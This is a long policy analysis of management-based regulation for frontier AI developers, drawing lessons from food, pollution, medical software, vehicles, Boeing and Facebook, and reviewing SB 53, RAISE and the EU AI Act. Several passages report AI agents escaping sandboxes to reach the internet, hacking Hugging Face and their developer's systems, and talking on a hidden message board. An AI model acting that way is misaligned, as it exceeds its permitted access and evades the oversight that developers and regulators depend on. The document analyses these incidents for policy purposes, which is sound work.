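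*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains how plants could fall so far short with an inspector on the premises. The inspectors could see whether staff were following a plan, but they usually lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan. The 47 plants were under 1 per cent of the total, so the others may have done better. Still, an AI regulator could easily end up in the same position as these inspectors, able to check whether a developer follows its process but not whether the process is valid.

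### Making companies plan

*Management-based regulation* requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan but doesn't prescribe the measures. A government that wants safe meat could instead tell every plant which refrigerator to install, or set a limit on bacteria and test the meat. Rules about equipment work best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, because one solution suits them all. Rules about results work when the government can measure results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where companies differ or their technology is changing, and results are expensive to measure.

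Food safety and chemical safety are both hard to regulate through testing alone. Meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back, and meat safety rules cover products ranging from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza. Chemical accidents are rare, and no simple test can show that a factory handles its chemicals safely.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends the same approach, management-based regulation, for AI. It compares this kind of regulation to a dog's leash, which protects passers-by only if someone is holding the other end. Coglianese and Crum favor it because AI is too varied for prescriptive rules, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025).

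How firmly the government has to hold on depends on what companies would do anyway. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four situations.

| Does planning pay for the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

They think the last row is probably the most common. A company in that position compares the cost of obeying with the penalty it expects for disobeying. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $50 million in delayed sales, and the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing that it is missing. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the safeguard the cheaper choice. If the regulator had a 50 per cent chance of noticing, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough.

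Enforcement can also backfire by discouraging companies from looking for hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company believes there is a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a hazard that the government will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The average value falls to minus $100,000, so the company would rather not plan.

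Holden Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic, where finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous pause. A law that only makes companies fix what they find will therefore discourage them from searching. The government also has to require the search and be able to check it. Coglianese and Lazer suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing companies that falsify data and having an independent party take some of the measurements.

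### What the measurements show

The early figures on food look good, but they only compare results before and after HACCP began, so other changes in farming or cooking could explain part of the improvement. The Department of Agriculture found Salmonella between 10 and 60 per cent less often afterwards, depending on the kind of meat. Illnesses from the seven main bacteria that US health officials track fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. The evidence from chemical plants is weaker still. Damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal planning rule dates from 1992.

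Pollution laws offer a better test. During the 1990s, 14 US states made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, without telling them what to cut or by how much. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares changes in toxic releases at factories that came under these laws with changes at those that did not, using records from just over 31,000 plants. A national trend, such as the spread of cleaner machinery, would affect both groups, so the comparison removes much of its influence.

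Toxic releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more at plants that state law required to plan than at comparable plants. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports an earlier version of this result, in which the difference was nearly 60,000 pounds. But the effect faded and was no longer detectable about six years after a state adopted its law. A plausible explanation is that managers find the cheap improvements when they write a factory's first plan and find less in later ones. An AI developer would not run out of hazards in the same way, since each new model may bring new ones, but its managers could still lose interest in looking for them.

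Another study of such laws, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, puts the fall at only about 12 per cent. It was 24 per cent in the states that acted early and 5 per cent in those that acted late. The early states may have cared more about pollution and enforced their laws more strictly. If so, a government that copies the wording of a successful law can't count on the same result. Both studies also rely on factories' own reports. A factory that starts measuring more carefully may report more pollution while producing less, and one that expects no checks can report any figure.

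Voluntary schemes have done worse. Coglianese and Nash describe a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency set up with metal finishers in 1998. Around 300 firms joined and could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme existed. Firms that were already improving had signed up. Similarly, careful AI developers may have been the most willing to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so their care may not be a result of the frameworks.

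*Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) cites earlier research in which mandatory schemes had the "clearest and strongest effects", but warns that there is little evidence either way. Nearly a decade later, the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* still judged claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation "too often anecdotal". The evidence supports a modest expectation that laws that require planning can reduce harm for some years, but none of it measures whether they prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to show up in yearly figures.

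### Compliance for show

Companies can also build a compliance system that changes very little. When Krawiec published *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, a company could reduce its liability in many areas of American law by showing that it had an "effective" internal compliance system. Krawiec found little evidence that such systems prevented misconduct and growing evidence that they did not. The outward signs of a good system are easy to copy, and courts and regulators find it hard to judge afterwards whether it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy the system, keep breaking the law and face a smaller penalty when caught.

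Honest companies also lose out, because they pay for extra procedures that may do nothing. Even a company with committed managers will have some violations if it is large enough, and it risks harsh treatment if it has less paperwork than its competitors, so it adds more. Krawiec doesn't accuse most managers of bad faith and thinks many use their systems sincerely, but objects to a law that rewards sincere and cynical managers alike.

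These findings seem to conflict with the pollution results because the two concern different incentives. Using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money. Massachusetts law required factories to make plans but not to carry them out, yet about 80 per cent of the factories surveyed said they had carried out at least some of their projects. Krawiec, by contrast, is concerned with conduct that companies profit from. An AI developer that delays a launch to finish its safeguards gives up revenue, so its position is closer to that of Krawiec's companies than to that of the Massachusetts factories, at least when the safeguards are expensive.

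*Compliance Management Systems* (2020), a later review by Nash and Coglianese, is less pessimistic than Krawiec. Companies with such systems tend to have somewhat fewer violations and manage risk somewhat better. But a system usually isn't enough without managers who care about the result. Those managers are also more likely to adopt one, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the system itself.

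Coglianese and Nash had seen the same difficulty in research on pulp and paper mills, which performed better if their managers were committed to the environment. A law can more easily make a company hold a safety meeting than make the people who attend want to find problems.

### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

Medical software is the closest precedent for trusting a developer with products it has not yet built. Developers update medical apps far more often than manufacturers change pacemakers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that its product-by-product reviews were too slow. In July 2017 it announced a pilot of software precertification, and in September it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Fitbit, from more than 100 applicants.

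The FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that passed could release lower-risk software without a review and get a faster review for riskier software. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use. The approval would have covered later products in advance, with monitoring to catch mistakes.

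In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot before it reached that stage, concluding that it couldn't put the scheme into practice without new legislation. The law required the FDA to judge devices rather than companies. The agency could try the method only on products that used one existing route to market, which left few to study, and it had limited power to make participants hand over information. The pilot failed mainly for these legal reasons, and it didn't establish whether a high score for culture predicts safer software, the result that would have mattered most for AI.

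Congress gave the FDA a narrower power in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. In guidance for AI devices that it completed two years later, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess the benefits and risks.

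For example, the plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might let its maker release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided they still find at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test images. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

The FDA approves a process here, but only for one device and a list of changes worked out in advance. This works because the maker can predict what the next version will do. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't, and the abilities nobody listed most need checking. A regulator could still use part of this approach by letting a developer update a model freely within tested limits and requiring a new review as soon as the model exceeds them.

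### Certificates for car makers

Car regulators went further than the FDA, and kept a check on each product. Two UN regulations, on cybersecurity and software updates, took effect in January 2021. Under the cybersecurity regulation, an approval authority examines how the manufacturer finds and handles cyber risks across all its vehicles, from design until after sale. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The regulation on software updates works in much the same way.

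A manufacturer needs these certificates to get a new type of vehicle approved, but it must also show how it assessed and reduced the risks of that type, and the authority tests a sample vehicle to check that the protections are in place. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also go back to the authority before sending out an update that affects something the authority approved.

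The European Union applied the cybersecurity rules to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics didn't comply. This is good evidence that manufacturers could not satisfy the rules with paperwork alone, but we can't infer from it whether hackers now succeed less often.

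The UN has taken a similar approach to automated driving. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles completed draft rules under which a manufacturer would need an audited safety management system, a safety case for the driving system, tests on tracks and real roads, and monitoring of vehicles in use. The driving system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is vague, but it lets inspectors judge the system against something other than the manufacturer's own plan.

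This is the most useful of the four precedents for AI developers. The certificate covers the company's future work, but it expires, and each new product still has to pass its own evaluation.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees make some safety findings on its behalf. Since 2009 it has authorised a whole unit inside Boeing to do this, staffed by Boeing employees whom Boeing chose. Each new aircraft still needed the FAA's approval, but Boeing's staff could do much of the checking.

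When certification of the 737 MAX began, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Some delegation was unavoidable because the FAA had far fewer engineers than Boeing, but the FAA delegated more during the period in which Boeing made its most dangerous change to the plane.

The change was to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not, and Boeing had not sent them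 a revised safety assessment.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that 39 per cent of the Boeing unit's members who answered an internal survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. This suggests that the delegated checkers were not as independent as the arrangement required. But independence alone might not have prevented the crashes, because an engineer with no fear of management would still have approved the old version of MCAS if nobody had sent the new one. The failure resembles the one before the Hugging Face attack, when different groups at OpenAI each had part of the information.

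In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual members of the company units that certify aircraft on its behalf, and barred companies from interfering with their work. By then the FAA had also taken back issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It returned some of that work to Boeing only in September 2025, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA could take over this work because it still had inspectors who knew how to do it. A government that relied entirely on AI developers' own testers would have nobody to take over from them.

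### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme covering new and existing products, and to have an outside professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

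PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet in December 2015, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data about its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public found out how serious this was in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

The assessor may have been careful. Under the order, it could test whether Facebook followed its own programme, and much of the evidence came from statements by Facebook's managers. If the programme didn't adequately cover what outside app developers did with data, an assessor could complete every check and still miss the problem. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework could likewise miss risks that the framework doesn't adequately cover.

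The FTC changed these terms in 2019, when it also fined Facebook $5 billion. The assessor now needs the FTC's approval and must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Assessments under the old terms had not reported such problems.

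The FTC then proposed barring the company, by now called Meta, from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. None of the outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI has that kind of power. It would give a company a strong reason to fix its process quickly but also to want a lenient assessor, so it would be safe only if someone other than the company appointed the assessor.

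### Which conditions hold for AI developers

AI fits the two conditions that make management-based regulation attractive. The worst harms are too rare to count, and models change so quickly that a list of required safeguards would soon be out of date. AI also has an advantage over most earlier cases, because so few companies build frontier models that a regulator could afford to keep a team at each one. By contrast, the main federal rule on chemical safety covers more than 25,000 sites. The FDA could visit fish processors only once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line it had come to inspect wasn't running.

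It is less clear that AI developers know enough about their hazards. Management-based regulation relies on a company understanding its hazards better than the government does. A meat processor knows which bacteria to look for, even if it doesn't know where they are today. AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, but Stelling and colleagues found them weak at discovering new kinds of risk. A law can make a developer look harder for risks, and share and act on what it knows, but much of what it needs to know may still be undiscovered.

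The incentives are also worse than in the pollution cases. Developers have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, and many safeguards also make a product more reliable. But the expensive steps, such as holding back a finished model, put developers in the last row of the table, where the government has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer warn that without enforcement, companies may treat the process as a formality.

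AI regulators also lack an independent measure of the result. The Department of Agriculture backs up its planning rules with limits on Salmonella and E. coli, and car authorities test the vehicle as well as reviewing its maker's paperwork. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, so an inspector would have no comparable limit to apply.

The hardest condition to meet may be the one the meat inspectors failed, which is that the regulator must be able to recognise good management. Coglianese and Lazer point out that this is difficult for the same reasons that it is difficult to prescribe equipment or measure results. A regulator of AI would need people who can read a developer's hazard analysis and notice what is missing. Even with a handful of companies to cover, it would face the same shortage of skilled people as the outside assessors.

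## Laws that regulate developers' internal processes

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits, build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and accept liability for catastrophic harm. According to Lawfare, Newsom shared the bill's aim but thought the bill was poorly suited to the pace of the technology. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

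SB 53, the law that followed in September 2025, is a fairly pure case of management-based regulation and relies more on trust than on verification. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators had dropped several provisions to meet objections, including independent audits from 2030 and a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers.

### California's SB 53

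The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased models from theft, and risks from internal use. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so it can loosen a rule before disclosing the change.

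Whenever a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

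California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office keeps these reports confidential, along with developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised overview of the incidents each year. SB 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a developer's records or test its models. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will therefore probably depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

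The law protects some employees who give such tips. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

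These protections don't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, even if that engineer is the first to notice something like the message board at OpenAI. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also don't cover disclosures to outside assessors, so Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, could not rely on this part of SB 53 for those conversations.

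A large developer is liable if it doesn't publish a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### The attack that nobody had to report

Ten months after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the state, the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

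The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents communicated in secret during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that this part of the definition applied. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

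California's reporting threshold is too high, because reports are meant to help prevent the next accident. It resembles an aviation rule that requires airlines to report crashes but not near misses. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a regulator could have learned most from those events.

In August OpenAI asked for a stronger law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents' secret message board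 or their earlier break-in to OpenAI's own systems, although either could have served as a warning.

### New York and Illinois

In its amended form, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. Kwon and Casper describe the main differences. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The office therefore knows which companies to oversee, while California has to identify them itself. However, RAISE has no whistleblower provisions like California's, and it covers only models with some connection to New York. The governor's office announced fines of up to $1 million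 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has also enacted a law, Senate Bill 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with a similar bill in Michigan. This similarity helps developers, who can prepare much the same documents for every state. But a state that copies California's definitions may also copy the gap that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported.

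### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers may sign it to show that they comply.

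Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. They prepare a detailed Model Report for the regulator on each model they put on the market, and update it if the model's abilities change materially or something undermines their argument that the risk is acceptable. They still define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept.

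Europe's main advantage is enforcement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Act also lets the Commission order a model off the market.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
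| What developers write | Public framework; public report on each released model | Much the same | Framework; detailed report for the regulator on each model put on the market |
| What they report | Summaries of internal risk, by default every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
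| Who can look | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general can investigate | Financial regulator's office receives reports | Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million, equal to the maximum Californian fines for 900 violations. In the earlier example, where a safeguard costs $50 million and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, only a fine of more than $500 million would make a developer comply. The European maximum is high enough, but California's isn't unless a court counts hundreds of separate violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

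### The reward for a vague framework

Because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, each precise promise creates a legal risk. A developer that promised three weeks of independent testing but allowed only four days would clearly have broken the law. A competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" and also allowed four days would have a good defence.

OpenAI now has separate documents for its own rules and for legal compliance. Its own rules, which are stricter, are in its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and names as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI said the new document applies "relevant parts" of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations.

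OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework define dangerous hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. The governance framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk the company judges too high.

The document's other provisions give OpenAI similar discretion. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases". OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could comply without consulting any. The legal department decides which revisions are needed and oversees them. This is a sensible way to keep the document in line with the law, but other people are more likely than lawyers to notice that a test has stopped working.

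If OpenAI had kept developing Astra without specifying any safeguards, it would have broken its Preparedness Framework, but California would have struggled to fine it for that. The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as a framework under SB 53, whatever OpenAI calls it, because the law defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The law's ban on false statements also covers everything a developer says about how it manages such risks, so OpenAI could face a penalty if it falsely announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework.

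OpenAI's governance framework is vague, but it makes a few definite statements. For example, it describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. OpenAI published this on 28 May, at about the time its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The company could argue that it had restricted access and the agents broke out. That may be a good legal defence, since it promised to restrict access but did not promise that the restrictions would work.

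The law has improved what OpenAI writes in some ways. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which has its own threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory", and says the same of its loss-of-control tiers except where they concern AI improving itself, but it now has to describe both. Keeping two documents may also protect the stricter one, because if California fined developers for breaking any internal rule, their lawyers might advise them to delete the ambitious ones.

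SB 53 does little to make developers' safety policies last. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. The law didn't hinder this change, since it required only that Anthropic publish the new policy and give reasons. It also can't have been the main cause, because Holden Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year.

### The case for flexibility

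The best defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a source of evidence, and *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) develops this argument. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this problem by letting developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the developers' claims, and later laws can build on what those bodies learn.

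The argument has merit, because a detailed law written in 2023 would have required tests that the best models of 2026 pass easily. Regulators can also compare different frameworks. If one developer tests every month and another every six months, a regulator can eventually see which finds problems sooner.

Regulating developers' internal processes depends on the government receiving the evidence and being able to check it. A regulator learns very little from a framework that promises only "appropriate" measures. The Hugging Face attack provided the most useful evidence in the law's first year, and the public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, not because of any reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models.

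The people who might do the checking also move between governments and the companies. One of the Carnegie report's 13 writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This shows how few independent experts there are, though it doesn't discredit the argument.

To get more out of flexible rules, Martino Lena suggests that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make judgements about how to score tests. When OpenAI tested Astra's dangerous abilities, for example, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task if it hadn't refused. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behaviour. Under the proposal, developers would remain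 free to choose but would have to state and explain each choice in the same place.

The Commission could then see which developers make unusual choices and ask them why. It could not tell from the list which choices are safe enough, and Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed standards while the technology moves this fast. But the list would make vagueness easier to notice, because a developer that left an entry blank would stand out.

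### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws cover internal use, and Kwon and Casper consider them the most explicit attempts to address it among the rules they compared. But they also found three weaknesses that appear, in different forms, in American and European rules.

Developers can't tell exactly when their duties over internal use of a model begin. Under both SB 53 and RAISE, a framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how far the company relies on the model's output. A model may start as an experiment for ten researchers and end up writing most of the company's code without anyone deciding to deploy it.

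The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes most general-purpose models that companies use internally, because a company has to build such a model into a larger system first. They also think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to apply to AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Nobody has tested this reading. Even if it is right, developers have to submit the detailed Model Report only when they put a model on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company, the Commission mostly sees a general description of the developer's process.

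Regulators also see internal models only at intervals, while the models change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then retrains every day through February, adding new tools. By March the system may be far more capable. But the developer decides which changes are material, and if it judges each one too small to matter, it never has to disclose their combined effect. The next summary may reveal the change, but only in outline.

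The last weakness is that a regulator often needs information before it has the right to ask for it. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model files, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a covered model. The act's main penalty would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering it. New York's register lists the companies officials can ask, but not what those companies are running. The state summaries provide some information, but officials have no independent way to check them.

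Other industries give regulators more access at this stage. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have resident inspectors who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before the trials begin. Hungary has similarly proposed that EU safety teams work inside frontier AI developers.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company instead of the model would remove some of these problems. If a law applied to every developer above a certain size, officials wouldn't need to decide whether a model counts as deployed. Each developer would have to manage the risk from everything it builds, including future models and models it never sells. It also couldn't avoid the law by splitting one large change into many small ones.

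SB 53 uses revenue to identify large developers, but most of their duties concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition doesn't mention the computing power a larger model uses to produce training data for a smaller one. A developer could therefore build a small, very capable model that falls below the threshold. As training methods improve, dangerous models may increasingly fall below it.

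The revenue test would miss a start-up that raises $5 billion, trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research. With no sales, the company wouldn't count as large, so it wouldn't need a safety framework. Because it never releases the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it either. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements, but California would otherwise know very little about it. A test based on spending would catch this company and fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's aim of regulating the few firms that can afford to work at the frontier.

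Company-based rules also have a drawback, because a regulator that focuses on management may overlook a bad model made by a well-run firm. Car regulators guard against this by also approving each new type of vehicle.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule's effect also depends on which company in the supply chain it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a developer that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist company, such as a maker of medical software, that adapts it for customers. In the model, each company can pay to make the product safer, safer products earn more, and the two share the revenue.

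In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*. The developer first brings safety up to a level *a*, at a cost of *a*². The specialist then raises it from *a* to *s*, at a cost of (*s* − *a*)². If they share the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: *s*/2 − *a*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *a*)².

Without regulation, each company adds safety up to 0.25, where a little more would cost as much as it earns. Final safety is therefore 0.5, and each company makes 0.1875.

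Now suppose a regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.4, below the 0.5 the companies were already achieving, and holds only the specialist responsible. If the developer now adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4. That costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer makes 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it adds nothing and safety falls to 0.4.

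Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety requirement can make the product less safe if it is set below the level of safety the product would have without regulation. Some requirement will have this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't make the product less safe.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made without regulation. The law lets each company trust the other to do its part. An informal agreement could not, because once the developer had spent its share, the specialist would have gained by adding only 0.25.

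The result depends on several strong assumptions: customers pay for safety, the regulator can measure it as a single number, nobody breaks the rule, and the specialist can't make the product more dangerous. These assumptions fit the accuracy of medical software better than the risk that a model escapes during training, because no customer pays extra to reduce that risk.

The theorem is about weak rules that apply only to the companies that adapt an AI model, whereas SB 53 applies to the developer. It therefore doesn't support the claim that SB 53 could do harm, though the paper's title might suggest that. In the example above, a requirement on the developer alone would have no effect if it were below 0.25, because the developer would reach that level anyway. The paper's model is a better argument against leaving developers unregulated and making hospitals, banks and other users responsible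 for safety.

### Federal action on finished models

In 2026 the US government mostly acted on models rather than on companies' internal processes. In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

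Unlike SB 53, these measures can keep a particular model away from the public. But by the time officials get access, the developer may have used the model internally for months. A check 30 days before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, for example. Withdrawing a model also doesn't require the developer to change the process that produced it.

Three proposals in Congress would combine the two approaches. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

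Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it might leave developers to define adequate safety much as they do now. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a firm check on each product, but it still comes at release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would intervene most in companies' internal work. It would place government evaluators inside them, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

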